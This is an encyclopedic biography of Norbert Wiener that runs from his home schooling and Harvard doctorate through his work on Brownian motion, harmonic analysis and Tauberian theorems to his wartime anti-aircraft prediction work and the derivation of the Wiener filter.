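# Norbert Wiener: his life and work, from child prodigy to founder of cybernetics

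## Childhood, education and first jobs, 1894–1919

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death. He gave rigorous mathematical form to Brownian motion, the irregular movement of a small particle struck by the molecules of a fluid, and modern probability theory builds on that work. He also founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, counts him among the most original mathematicians of the twentieth century. He first became known to the public as a child prodigy, who entered college at eleven and earned a doctorate at eighteen.

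### Lessons at home

Wiener was born in Columbia, Missouri, where his father Leo taught languages at the state university. Leo was a Jew from Byelostok, then in the Russian Empire, and had emigrated alone at eighteen. He never earned a university degree, yet he became professor of Slavic languages at Harvard after the family moved to the Boston area.

At seven Wiener entered the third grade of a public school in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and soon moved up to the fourth. He read far ahead of his class, but his handwriting was poor and he still did sums on his fingers. Leo concluded that arithmetic drill bored him, took him out of school and started him on algebra instead. In *Ex-Prodigy*, the first volume of his memoirs, Wiener (1953) recalls that Leo would begin a lesson in an easy, conversational tone, which lasted until the boy's first mistake. Leo would then say a sharp "What!", order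 him to do it again and, if the second attempt was no better, let out a string of insults. Many lessons ended with Leo raging, the boy in tears and his mother trying to defend him. The lessons never lasted many hours, which partly explains how he got through them.

Leo's teaching centred on mathematics, Latin and German. Levinson, a mathematician and former student of Wiener's, writes in *Wiener's Life* that father and son worked through a standard series of school textbooks as far as analytic geometry. When a doctor told the boy to stop reading for six months to rest his eyes, Leo taught him aloud and had him do mathematics in his head. Norbert kept this skill for life, according to MacTutor's *Norbert Wiener*. The teaching had begun as a makeshift arrangement and became a plan once Leo saw how well it worked. Leo credited his method for the results. Segal reports that Norbert resented this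 and felt that his father gave too little credit to Norbert's ability.

Wiener's private reading went beyond anything Leo taught. One article described a nerve impulse as a chain of breakdowns along the fiber, like a row of blocks knocking each other over, and it made him want "to devise quasi-living automata." Levinson takes this as the early birth of cybernetics, but the memory is weak evidence for that claim because Wiener wrote it down some fifty years later, when cybernetics had already made him famous.

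### School, college and the doctorate

In the autumn of 1903, shortly before his ninth birthday, Wiener entered the high school at Ayer, Massachusetts, where his classmates were about seven years older. He graduated in 1906 at eleven and went on to Tufts College. Leo chose Tufts to spare him the strain of Harvard's entrance examinations and the publicity of attending Harvard at eleven. A New York newspaper still ran a full-page feature that October on "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World." Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* describes the feature from the copy in the MIT archives.

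Wiener graduated in mathematics in 1909, at fourteen. Physics and chemistry had impressed him more than his mathematics courses, and he admitted that a reading course on the theory of equations was over his head. He and a friend tried to build two electrical devices he had devised. One was a radio detector in which a magnetic field would compress iron filings and carbon powder, lowering their electrical resistance. The other was a transformer made of rotating glass disks, charged in parallel and discharged in series. Levinson thought both ideas were excellent and called him a prodigy in engineering, "if not in mathematics."

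Wiener wanted to be a biologist. He began graduate work in zoology at Harvard in the autumn of 1909, when he was fourteen, but failed within the year because he lacked the dexterity, eyesight and patience for laboratory work. Leo steered him to philosophy, in which Wiener had done well at Tufts, and Wiener went to Cornell on a scholarship in 1910. His coursework there was average, he could not follow a course on functions of a complex variable, and Cornell was not going to renew the scholarship. Leo arranged a transfer to the Harvard philosophy department, where Wiener started in September 1911.

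Wiener's master's degree probably came from Harvard, although some reference works credit Cornell. Wiener dates the degree to 1912, in the middle of his Harvard studies, and both Segal and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) agree.

At Harvard he learned the mathematical side of philosophy from Edward Huntington, who specialized in postulates, the basic assumptions of a mathematical theory. Huntington would write down postulates for some simple structure and ask the class for examples that satisfied all of them, then for examples that broke exactly one. An example that breaks only one postulate proves that this postulate does not follow from the others. Wiener meant to write his thesis under the philosopher Josiah Royce, but Royce fell ill, and Karl Schmidt of Tufts took over and suggested the topic.

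In *A Comparison Between the Treatment of the Algebra of Relations by Schröder*, Wiener (1913) compared two versions of the algebra of relations, which sets out laws for calculating with relations such as "parent of." Applying that relation twice gives "grandparent of," and reversing it gives "child of." The German logician Ernst Schröder had developed the subject as a kind of algebra. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had rebuilt it inside *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

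Wiener found the formal work easy, and Harvard gave him the doctorate in June 1913. Within months he had decided that he had "missed almost every issue of true philosophical significance." His main omission was the theory of types. Russell had discovered that careless reasoning about sets leads to contradiction. For example, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both belong and not belong to itself. To prevent this, Russell sorted objects into levels and let a set have members only from the level below. Much of the formal apparatus of *Principia* exists because of this restriction, so Wiener's comparison, which hardly discussed it, left out much of why the two systems differ. Russell thought the thesis inadequate for the same reason.

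### Cambridge, Göttingen and the ordered pair

Wiener went to the University of Cambridge on a Harvard traveling fellowship to study with Russell. He sailed after the summer of 1913, spent that Christmas with his family in Munich and was studying in Göttingen by the spring of 1914. Some accounts wrongly date his departure to 1914.

Russell gave Wiener two pieces of advice that mattered later. He said that a man who planned to specialize in the philosophy of mathematics might as well know some mathematics, and he suggested reading Einstein's 1905 papers, including the one on Brownian motion. Wiener read them in the library of the Deutsches Museum, the science museum in Munich.

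He also read *Principia Mathematica* with Russell in a class of three, and out of that class came his most lasting contribution to logic. Order matters in a relation: 1 is less than 2, but 2 is not less than 1. A set has no order, since {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set. *Principia* therefore handled relations separately from sets, with an additional assumption for them. Wiener saw that a suitably built set can record order after all. In modern notation he defined the ordered pair of *x* and *y* as

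(*x*, *y*) = {{{*x*}, ∅}, {{*y*}}}

where ∅ is the empty set. Take the numbers 1 and 2:

(1, 2) = {{{1}, ∅}, {{2}}}
(2, 1) = {{{2}, ∅}, {{1}}}

The empty set, ∅, marks the number that comes first. It appears beside {1} in the top line and beside {2} in the bottom line, so the two sets differ and preserve the order. The extra braces keep the members of each set on the same level, as the theory of types requires. A relation is then a set of ordered pairs, so the theory of relations needs no assumptions beyond those for sets. For example, "less than" among the numbers 1, 2 and 3 is the set {(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3)}.

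In 1921 the Polish mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski found a simpler definition, which is now the usual one:

(*x*, *y*) = {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}

In this definition, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}. The first element is the one that belongs to every inner set, so the definition needs no label and uses one fewer layer of braces. Under both definitions, two pairs are equal exactly when their first elements are equal and their second elements are equal, which is the only property a pair must have.

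Wiener says that he worked on his definition in connection with Russell's course, after the course had made him ashamed of his thesis. He also says that the work came out soon after he turned nineteen, which fits its publication in 1914. Some accounts place the definition in the thesis, but his own account rules this out fairly clearly. Russell showed no particular approval, and few others took an interest at the time.

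The mathematics lectures, given by G. H. Hardy, the leading English mathematician of the day, went deeper. Hardy started from the first principles of logic and went through set theory and the Lebesgue integral (a way of integrating functions too irregular for the older definition) to the basic theorems on functions of a complex variable. Wiener had been unable to follow much the same material at Cornell, but now he could. He later wrote that if he had to name one master in mathematics, it was Hardy. Segal thinks Hardy's personal encouragement probably helped make Wiener a mathematician.

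Russell was to spend the second half of the academic year at Harvard, so on his advice Wiener went to Göttingen, then a world center of mathematics. He got less from the teaching there. He could follow only parts of David Hilbert's course on differential equations, and he was not ready for the detail of Edmund Landau's course on group theory. The philosopher Edmund Husserl lectured in a German too subtle for him. The local mathematical society, where professors and students argued over papers before going to a café, made a lasting impression on him. He also had his first spell of obsessive research, living on black bread and cheese for a week while he wrote a paper on what he called synthetic logic.

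### The search for a post

Wiener was already sailing home when Britain and Germany went to war in August 1914. He returned to Cambridge that autumn on a second fellowship, found the university nearly closed, and finished the year at Columbia, where he took courses with the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that historians have neglected Wiener's philosophical training, and that Dewey's pragmatism especially shaped his later thinking. The general point is fair, since philosophy was his field until he was twenty-one. The case for Dewey's influence is weaker, because Wiener called the term at Columbia a makeshift and found Dewey too "word-minded" for someone who wanted symbols.

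Harvard hired him as an assistant in philosophy for 1915–16, and he gave a free course of lectures, as every Harvard PhD had the right to do. He wanted to improve on the method of postulates, which lists properties and assumes that some objects have them. He would instead construct the objects from simpler ones so that they had the properties automatically. George Birkhoff, the rising star of the mathematics department, attended and, by Levinson's account, found gaps in the reasoning. Wiener conceded that he had not foreseen some of the difficulties. Levinson thinks it plausible that successful lectures would have secured him a career in philosophy.

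As a student, Wiener had also talked a janitor into telling him some examination grades, and a former fellow student now accused him of bribery. The department cleared him, but the story still hurt him. When he looked for a permanent post in 1916, a Harvard professor told him that he did not merit much of a recommendation. Leo then pressed him to try mathematics and to register with teachers' agencies.

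The agencies found him a one-year teaching job at the University of Maine, where students dropped pennies in class to torment him. Bad eyesight kept him out of the army in 1917. He apprenticed in the turbine department of General Electric until Leo, sure that he was too clumsy for engineering, made him resign. He then enjoyed writing short articles for the *Encyclopedia Americana* in Albany. At one time or another he also tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis, Fermat's last theorem and the four-color problem, all three then unsolved, but each supposed proof failed.

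In 1918 the mathematician Oswald Veblen summoned Wiener to the army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, to compute range tables, which list how far a given gun throws a given shell at each angle of elevation, with corrections for factors such as wind, air pressure and powder charge. The old formulas were too slow and too crude, and they failed completely for antiaircraft fire. The Aberdeen group solved the differential equations of the shell's flight point by point, with slide rules and noisy hand-cranked machines. Wiener, who enlisted as a private that October, also did some work at the guns. He lay near the muzzle with a telephone and called out the moment of firing, the burst and every five seconds after it, so that distant observers could time the drift of the smoke and work out the wind aloft. Off duty he and his friends talked constantly about mathematics, in the nearest thing to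 Cambridge that he had found in America.

Wiener left the army in February 1919. His sister's fiancé, a young Harvard mathematician, had died in the influenza epidemic, and Wiener read the books he left, which included works on the Lebesgue integral and on functions whose variables are themselves functions. Wiener wrote that these books first gave him "a really good understanding of modern mathematics," at the age of twenty-four. Levinson calls the statement astounding, because Hardy had taught Wiener the Lebesgue integral five years earlier and any library could have supplied the rest. He concludes that Wiener was still an amateur in mathematics, as distinct from logic, and had never been a prodigy in it. Segal says that Wiener picked up the Cambridge lectures quickly, but the record mostly supports Levinson. At twenty-one, Wiener dropped a course of Birkhoff's because he could not keep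 up, though less gifted men of that age were following such courses without trouble.

Wiener worked for a few months as a reporter on the *Boston Herald*, which fired him because he could not write with enthusiasm about a general whom the paper wanted to make president. He hoped that Veblen would take him to Princeton with other Aberdeen men, but Veblen did not. Then William Osgood, a mathematician and Leo's colleague at Harvard, told Wiener of an opening at MIT, whose mathematics department existed mainly to teach calculus to engineers. The department hired him as an instructor for the autumn of 1919, with no promise of a permanent job. Levinson wonders whether Osgood would have bothered if Leo had not been his friend.

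Wiener believed all his life that Harvard had wronged him, largely because of antisemitism and, in particular, Birkhoff's hostility. Prejudice certainly existed, and Wiener recalls that faculty advisers routinely warned Jewish students against academic careers. He also ties his break with Harvard to President Lowell's attempt to limit the number of Jewish students, which he misremembers as happening while he was looking for a post. The quota dispute broke out in 1922, so it cannot have kept him from getting a job in 1916 or 1919. In his memoir he gives other reasons too, including that he was young, hard to manage and trained by the wrong people.

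Levinson answers that Harvard had given Wiener two fellowships and an assistantship, that a Harvard professor found him the MIT job, and that in 1916 nobody could honestly have recommended him highly. Wiener's research had slowed, it lay in a field that neither philosophers nor mathematicians much wanted, and the lectures had gone badly in front of Birkhoff. Levinson was writing for the American Mathematical Society's memorial issue and may have been inclined to defend the profession. Still, most of his facts come from Wiener's own memoir, and they are enough to explain the 1916 refusal without any ill will. They do not rule it out, though, and a Jewish candidate with a doubtful record probably got less benefit of the doubt than others did.

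## Mathematics at MIT: Brownian motion and harmonic analysis, 1919–1940

At MIT Wiener taught elementary calculus for more than twenty hours a week, among colleagues who encouraged his ideas even when they could not follow them. He arrived with a research problem from I. A. Barnett, a young mathematician who had visited him in the summer of 1919. Wiener had asked him for a good question about functions whose variables are themselves functions, and Barnett suggested integration in function space, which means averaging over a collection of curves instead of a collection of numbers. Levinson traces all of Wiener's greatest achievements to this suggestion.

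### Probabilities for whole paths

To average a quantity over the numbers between 0 and 1, one weights each stretch of numbers by its length, but sets of curves have no obvious length. In 1918 Percy Daniell, an English mathematician working in Houston, published a method that doesn't require one. It starts with a class of simple quantities whose averages are easy to define and obey a few rules (for example, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages). Daniell proved that these averages extend to a much wider class, made up of limits of the simple quantities. In November 1919 Wiener submitted a paper on how to apply this method to curves, as Shafer and Vovk (2006) recount in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. He still had no natural reason to count some curves as more probable than others.

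He looked for one in physics. A 1920 article by the British physicist G. I. Taylor led him to try turbulence, where the important averages depend on the whole course of a motion, but it proved too complicated. He then turned to Brownian motion, which he had read about on Russell's advice. Einstein and other physicists had calculated where a particle was likely to be at a given time, but Wiener asked about the curve that a single particle traces. In August 1920 he wrote to his sister from Paris that he was making "a little headway" and would have "a peach of a problem" to work on when he met Maurice Fréchet, a French pioneer of the subject.

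Take a particle that moves along a line from time 0 to time 1 and starts at position 0. Wiener treated each possible path *x*(*t*) as one point in a space of paths. Two assumptions from the physical theory govern the probabilities:

- The displacement between times *s* and *t* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance *t* − *s*, the elapsed time.
- Displacements over separate time intervals are independent.

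Wiener's early papers use a variance of half the elapsed time, which only changes the unit of distance.

Because the displacements are independent, their probabilities multiply. The probability density for a path to be at *x*₁ at time *t*₁ and at *x*₂ at a later time *t*₂ is therefore

[1/√(2π*t*₁)] exp(−*x*₁²/2*t*₁) × [1/√(2π(*t*₂ − *t*₁))] exp(−(*x*₂ − *x*₁)²/2(*t*₂ − *t*₁))

and each further time adds one more factor of the same kind. This formula covers any question about finitely many times. It does not directly cover a question such as how high the path climbs, which depends on every instant. Here Wiener used Daniell's method. The highest point of a continuous path is the limit of the highest positions at 2, 4, 8 and more equally spaced times, so its average is the limit of averages that the formula supplies. The probability of a set of paths is the average of a quantity that equals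 1 for paths in the set and 0 for all others.

The result is Wiener measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of continuous paths so that a random path behaves like Brownian motion. Shafer and Vovk point out that Wiener defined averages first and derived probabilities from them, while modern textbooks do the reverse. In his best-known paper on the subject, "Differential-Space" (1923), he also derived the normal distribution using a method from the French mathematician Paul Lévy. He divided the time into *n* equal steps and treated the *n* displacements as the coordinates of a point inside a sphere in *n*-dimensional space. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere inside the sphere, then as *n* grows, the distribution of the particle's position at any fixed time approaches a normal distribution.

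### Paths without velocity

The French physicist Jean Perrin, whose experiments had confirmed Einstein's theory, had remarked that Brownian paths resembled certain curves known to mathematicians that are continuous but have no direction at any point. In *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion*, Genthon (2020) traces this remark through Wiener's work from 1921 to 1933.

The particle has no velocity because the distance it typically moves is the square root of the elapsed time. In one second it typically moves a distance of 1, for an apparent speed of 1. In 0.0001 second it moves 0.01, for an apparent speed of 100, and in a hundred-millionth of a second it moves 0.0001, for an apparent speed of 10,000. A velocity is the value that these speeds approach as the interval shrinks, but here they grow without limit.

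Wiener gave a first proof in 1923. It uses the sum of the squared displacements over *n* equal steps between time 0 and time 1. If the speed never exceeds some value *M*, each displacement is at most *M*/*n* and the sum is at most *M*²/*n*, which shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. On a Brownian path each squared displacement averages 1/*n*, so the sum averages 1 for every *n*. Its spread around 1 also shrinks as *n* grows, and with 10,000 steps the standard deviation is about 0.014. Paths of bounded speed therefore have probability 0.

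This left open whether a path might have a velocity at isolated moments. In 1933 Wiener and two younger mathematicians, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund, proved that with probability 1 a path has no velocity at any moment. They used a method from Wiener's work of 1930, which matches paths with the numbers between 0 and 1 so that the probability of a set of paths equals the length of the matching set of numbers. For example, the paths that lie above 0 at both *t* = ½ and *t* = 1 have probability 3/8, so they are matched with an interval of length 3/8. Further conditions on the paths correspond to shorter intervals inside it, and in the limit a single number corresponds to a single path. Averages over paths can then be calculated with the ordinary Lebesgue integral.

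Wiener knew that a real particle has a velocity. He described his model as an idealization in which the molecules are infinitely small and the collisions are continuous. In another paper of 1921 he had given the particle a velocity, to see whether Einstein's formula for the mean squared displacement required successive displacements to be independent. He concluded that dropping the assumption changed the result by about one part in a hundred million. Genthon found that Wiener had omitted a factor of 1/*t*. The estimate is about right for a time of one second, but the possible error grows as the time gets shorter. The idealization is therefore excellent for any interval an observer could time through a microscope, and breaks down only at far shorter times. The physicists Leonard Ornstein and George Uhlenbeck worked out a theory for those times, in which the particle has a velocity, but there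 was little contact between their work and Wiener's.

Few people noticed Wiener's theory at first, though Segal names Lévy and the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér as exceptions. Daniell also applied his integral to Brownian motion, in 1921, but apparently nobody noticed until the 1970s. Scholars disagree about how much Wiener contributed to the modern foundations of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov laid in 1933. Segal thinks Kolmogorov's theory looks in considerable part like a synthesis of Wiener's work with abstract integration theory. Shafer and Vovk, who studied Kolmogorov's sources, give Wiener little role. Kolmogorov's 1931 article on random processes in continuous time does not cite Wiener or mention probabilities for whole paths. I find their evidence more direct, and Segal admits to some hindsight. Wiener's influence on probability came mostly from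 the 1940s on, when random processes became a large field with Brownian motion as its central example.

In the 1920s mathematicians knew Wiener better for his work on potential theory, which includes problems like finding the steady temperature inside a body from the temperature on its surface. Within about two years he defined a solution even for very irregular surfaces, and found a geometric test for whether the solution takes the prescribed value at a given point on the surface.

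### Heaviside's calculus and the spectrum

His next large problem came from MIT's electrical engineers. D. C. Jackson, who headed their department, asked him to justify the calculus of Oliver Heaviside, an English engineer who had treated differentiation as if it were a number *p*. Suppose a circuit obeys *y*′ + *y* = 1 after someone switches it on at time 0, with *y* = 0 at the start. Heaviside's method turns this into (*p* + 1)*y* = 1 and then into

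*y* = 1/(*p* + 1) = 1/*p* − 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ − …

If 1/*p* means integration from time 0, the terms are *t*, *t*²/2, *t*³/6 and so on. The answer is *t* − *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 − … = 1 − *e*^(−*t*), which is correct, but the method gives no justification for dividing by a differentiation.

Wiener's explanation, published in 1926, starts from pure oscillations. Differentiating *e*^(*iωt*) multiplies it by *iω*, so for a single frequency *ω*, Heaviside's *p* is the number *iω*. Wiener split the input into bands of frequency and used, in each band, an expansion that converges there. Wiener's paper also treats telegraph signals, as Almira and Romero (2009) point out in *A note about Norbert Wiener and his contribution to Harmonic Analysis*. These signals have no derivative where they jump, yet engineers needed them to satisfy a differential equation. Wiener multiplied the equation by a smooth function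 and used integration by parts to shift the derivatives onto that function. Almira and Romero conclude that he introduced distributions two decades before Laurent Schwartz. This seems too strong, because Wiener defined what mathematicians now call a weak solution, while Schwartz built a general calculus around that kind of idea.

The method needed a form of harmonic analysis (breaking a function or signal down into oscillations of different frequencies) that worked for very general inputs. The two existing forms were Fourier series, for functions that repeat exactly, and Fourier integrals, for functions that die away so that their total energy is finite. Electrical noise and sunlight, treated as lasting indefinitely, neither repeat exactly nor die away. The older theory suited the light of sodium vapor, which is concentrated in a few bright lines, better than sunlight, which spreads over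 a continuous range of colors.

Wiener's solution was to analyze an average of the signal instead of the signal itself. Taylor's article on turbulence had used a correlation of this kind. The autocorrelation of a signal *f* is the average product of the signal with a time-shifted copy of itself, which shows how far its past resembles its future:

φ(τ) = lim (1/2*T*) ∫ *f*(*t* + τ) *f*(*t*) *dt*

where the integral runs from −*T* to *T* and *T* goes to infinity. With no shift, φ(0) is the average of *f*², which is the signal's power.

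For *f*(*t*) = 2 cos 3*t*, the product *f*(*t* + τ)*f*(*t*) is 4 cos(3*t* + 3τ) cos 3*t*, which equals 2 cos(6*t* + 3τ) + 2 cos 3τ. The first term averages to 0 over time, so the autocorrelation is φ(τ) = 2 cos 3τ. It keeps the frequency, 3, and the power, φ(0) = 2, but loses the phase, so 2 cos(3*t* + 1) has the same autocorrelation. It does not decay as τ grows, because a regular wave repeats after any whole number of cycles.

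With noise, the resemblance fades. Suppose that φ(τ) = *e*^(−|τ|), so that the signal is nearly unrelated to its own values a long time earlier. Wiener proved that an autocorrelation, if it is continuous, can be written as

φ(τ) = ∫ *e*^(*iωτ*) *dS*(*ω*)

where *S*(*ω*) is the total power at frequencies up to *ω*. This is the signal's spectrum, the distribution of its power over frequencies. For 2 cos 3*t*, *S* jumps by 1 at *ω* = −3 and again at *ω* = 3 and is flat everywhere else, like a pair of sodium lines. (Complex exponentials split each real oscillation between a positive and a negative frequency.) For the noise, *S* rises smoothly, with density 1/[π(1 + *ω*²)]. Half of its power lies between −1 and 1 and the rest spreads over higher frequencies without any jump.

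Brownian motion supplied examples that the theory had lacked. According to Wiener, nobody had given a fully satisfactory example of a motion with a continuous spectrum. He found that feeding random impulses into a circuit that can vibrate produces such a motion. He later traced the statistical character of communication theory to this work and used autocorrelation again in his wartime work on prediction.

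### The Tauberian theorem

One step was missing from the harmonic analysis. Wiener needed the power he computed from frequencies to equal the power he computed from the signal, and this came down to showing that two averages of a nonnegative function *F* have the same limit:

lim (1/*T*) ∫ *F*(*t*) *dt* (integral from 0 to *T*, as *T* → ∞)

lim (2/πε) ∫ *F*(*t*) (sin² ε*t*)/*t*² *dt* (integral from 0 to ∞, as ε → 0)

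The first average weights all times up to *T* equally, while the second uses weights that taper off. Wiener was trying to prove this at Göttingen in 1926 when an English friend, A. E. Ingham, told him that it was a Tauberian theorem, which shows how a function behaves from how its averages behave, under an added condition. Hardy and his collaborator J. E. Littlewood had solved similar problems.

Wiener did not adapt their methods. He replaced *T* by *e*^*x* and *t* by *e*^*y*, so that stretching the range of an average becomes sliding a fixed pattern of weights along a line. Both averages then have the form ∫ *K*(*x* − *y*) *f*(*y*) *dy*, where the kernel *K* gives the weights. In its simplest form, the theorem in his memoir of 1932 is this. Let *f* be bounded, and let *K* be an integrable kernel whose weights add up to 1. Suppose the average of *f* with kernel *K* tends to a limit *a* as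 *x* goes to infinity. If the Fourier transform of *K*,

*k*(*u*) = ∫ *K*(*t*) *e*^(*iut*) *dt*

is not zero for any real *u*, then the average of *f* with every other such kernel also tends to *a*. If *f* also changes slowly enough, its average over a very narrow window is almost *f* itself, and *f* must tend to *a* too.

The theorem fails without the condition on *k*. For example, the average of *f*(*y*) = sin *y* over any window of length 2π is 0, because the window covers exactly one cycle, so the average has a limit as the window moves to infinity. But over a window of length π centered at *x*, the average is (2/π) sin *x*, which oscillates between about −0.64 and 0.64 and has no limit. The transform of the longer window is zero at *u* = 1, the frequency of sin *y*, so averaging over that window removes the oscillation, and it can't be recovered from the result.

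The proof uses the condition in the same way. Wiener tried to produce a second kernel *K*₁ by averaging the first kernel, *K*, again with another kernel *R*. Their Fourier transforms then satisfy *k*₁ = *r* × *k*, so *r* = *k*₁/*k*, which is undefined where *k* is zero. He also had to make sure that *r* comes from an integrable kernel, so at first he made an extra assumption about *K*. In 1931 he removed this assumption with a lemma: if a function has an absolutely convergent Fourier series (the sizes of its coefficients have a finite sum) and is never zero, its reciprocal has such a series too. Levinson thought that this lemma, in the abstract form that the Soviet mathematician Israel Gelfand gave it, had become much better known than the Tauberian theorems.

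The theorem also has an application in number theory. Wiener's student Shikao Ikehara proved a variant of it that gives one of the simplest proofs of the prime number theorem, according to which the number of primes below *n* is approximately *n*/log *n* for large *n*.

### Engineering, and Hardy's doubt

Wiener and Eberhard Hopf, a mathematician who came to MIT at Wiener's invitation, solved the equation *f*(*x*) = ∫ *K*(*x* − *y*) *f*(*y*) *dy*, where *y* runs only from 0 to infinity. The Wiener–Hopf equation arises in many problems with a boundary or a starting time, including the diffraction of waves. Its solution depends on treating the Fourier transform as a function of a complex variable.

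Wiener pursued the same approach with Paley, who visited MIT in 1932–33 and died in a skiing accident before they could finish their book, *Fourier Transforms in the Complex Domain* (1934). They showed that no electrical filter that responds only to past input can completely block a whole band of frequencies. Wiener recalled that Paley took this as a "chess problem," while Wiener himself saw that the limits engineers had run into were "precisely those which prevent the future from influencing the past."

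Hardy was not convinced, and once asked Levinson whether Wiener's claims about the applied origin of his work were a "pose." Levinson said they were decidedly not. He pointed out that Wiener's memoirs show a close knowledge of physicists such as Gibbs and Maxwell but hardly describe what most mathematicians did, and that Wiener had to learn about Hardy's own work on Tauberian theorems from Ingham. Hardy's suspicion is understandable, since Wiener wrote up his results as rigorous pure mathematics, which few engineers could use. But Jackson's request and the work on filters are hard to reconcile with a pose. The Brownian work is less clear, because Barnett's question was purely mathematical and Wiener looked for a physical model afterwards.

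### Recognition

MIT promoted Wiener to assistant professor in 1924, associate professor in 1929 and full professor in 1932. Around the time of the last two promotions, he published his two major memoirs, on generalized harmonic analysis (1930) and Tauberian theorems (1932). Wiener explained things badly, so Jacob Tamarkin, a Russian émigré at Brown University, helped him write the first. Tamarkin and Hardy also did much to make his work known. In 1933 the American Mathematical Society awarded the Bôcher Prize jointly to Wiener and Marston Morse.

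Wiener thought this was slow and grudging. He saw himself as an outsider who would have to force any recognition he got, and resolved to be "too dangerous to be ignored." Levinson replies that the Society awarded the Bôcher Prize only every five years and gave it to Wiener at the first opportunity after the two memoirs. That is a good answer for the harmonic analysis, but the Brownian work, which Segal considers Wiener's most original, had waited much longer. Segal also notes that Wiener received few offers from leading departments, and allows that antisemitism may have played some part.

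Wiener spent 1935–36 at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zong (2020), in *Blaschke, Osgood, Wiener, Hadamard and the Early Development of Modern Mathematics*, dates the family's arrival to 15 August 1935 and their departure to 19 May 1936. Wiener lectured on Fourier series, Fourier integrals and the Lebesgue integral. He also recommended Loo-Keng Hua, a self-taught assistant in the department, to Hardy, and Hua's two years at Cambridge became a turning point in his career. Yuk-Wing Lee, an electrical engineer at Tsinghua, had worked with Wiener at MIT. There they had devised a network that could approximate any physically possible circuit response, and they later sold the rights to AT&T. At Tsinghua, they tried to build a computing machine that would replace the rotating shafts of existing machines with much faster electrical circuits. Wiener later chose 1935 as the point when he had become,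 to some degree, an independent master of his craft.

Back at MIT he worried that his powers were declining, and began greeting colleagues with "Tell me, am I slipping?" They always denied it, and then usually had to praise whatever he was working on. In 1938 he published "The Homogeneous Chaos," which breaks down a quantity that depends on a Brownian path into uncorrelated parts: a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Segal considers it Wiener's only later mathematical work to match the depth of his earlier achievements.

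## Predicting the path of aircraft and the idea of feedback, 1940–1943

In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the former MIT engineer who directed American war research, to volunteer his services, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003). Wiener's main war work later became fire control, the calculation of where and when to aim a gun at a moving target. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, found no mention of prediction in Wiener's letters before late 1940. That November, Wiener told a visiting official that he wanted to apply the mathematics of communication networks to servomechanisms, motors that move something heavy, such as a gun, to a desired position and correct their own errors.

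On 1 December the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded that year, issued a contract for a general theory of prediction. Wiener hired Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked for IBM and Sperry Gyroscope. Bigelow designed the apparatus and took notes while Wiener scribbled on a blackboard.

### Aiming ahead of the target

An aircraft flying at 150 meters a second moves 2,250 meters during a shell's 15-second flight, so the gunner must aim that far ahead of it. Existing instruments measured the aircraft's position and velocity and assumed that it would fly straight on. Small tracking errors can ruin this calculation. If the operator's aim swings 5 meters to either side of the aircraft every 10 seconds, which is about the usual period of such errors, the measured velocity is wrong by up to 3 meters a second. After 15 seconds, the predicted point is up to 47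 meters off. Wiener counted a shell burst as a hit only if it was within 40 yards (37 meters) of the aircraft.

His first attempt used Heaviside's *p*, which stands for differentiation. Taylor's series gives

*f*(*t* + *h*) = *f*(*t*) + *hp f*(*t*) + (*h*²*p*²/2) *f*(*t*) + … = *e*^(*hp*) *f*(*t*)

so a circuit that performed the operation *e*^(*hp*) would produce the value of *f* at a time *h* in the future. No stable circuit can do this exactly. Wiener tried approximations on MIT's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer that Bush had developed. The better an approximation predicted straight flight, the more wildly it overshot when the aircraft turned. Each differentiation multiplies an oscillation by its frequency, and a sharp turn, like tracking noise, contains many high frequencies. In his final report to the committee, Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire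 Control*, explains that he therefore had to find the best compromise between accuracy and stability.

### The best forecast from past data

Wiener treated the observed track *x*(*t*) as a signal *s*(*t*), the aircraft's true path, plus noise from tracking errors. He predicted the signal *h* seconds ahead by a weighted sum of past observations:

predicted *s*(*t* + *h*) = ∫ *K*(*u*) *x*(*t* − *u*) *du*

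Here *K*(*u*) is the weight on the observation made *u* seconds ago, and *u* runs from 0 to infinity because the gunner has no future observations. The best weights are those with the smallest mean squared error, *E*, between the prediction and the true position. Multiplying out the square gives

*E* = φₛ(0) − 2 ∫ *K*(*u*) φₛₓ(*h* + *u*) *du* + ∫∫ *K*(*u*) *K*(*v*) φₓ(*u* − *v*) *du dv*

where φₛ and φₓ are the autocorrelations of the signal and the observed track. The cross-correlation φₛₓ(τ) is the average product of *s*(*t* + τ) and *x*(*t*). The error therefore depends only on these averages.

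To find the minimum, add a small multiple of any other function, ε*g*(*u*), to the weights. To first order in ε, the error changes by

2ε ∫ *g*(*u*) [∫ *K*(*v*) φₓ(*u* − *v*) *dv* − φₛₓ(*h* + *u*)] *du*

If the bracket were not zero for some range of *u*, a suitable *g* would reduce the error. The best weights therefore satisfy

φₛₓ(*h* + *u*) = ∫ *K*(*v*) φₓ(*u* − *v*) *dv* for every *u* ≥ 0

Wiener had solved this type of equation with Hopf. The equation means that the error of the best prediction is uncorrelated with every past observation, since otherwise that observation could still improve the prediction. The result is the Wiener filter, the linear rule that estimates a signal from noisy data with the smallest mean squared error.

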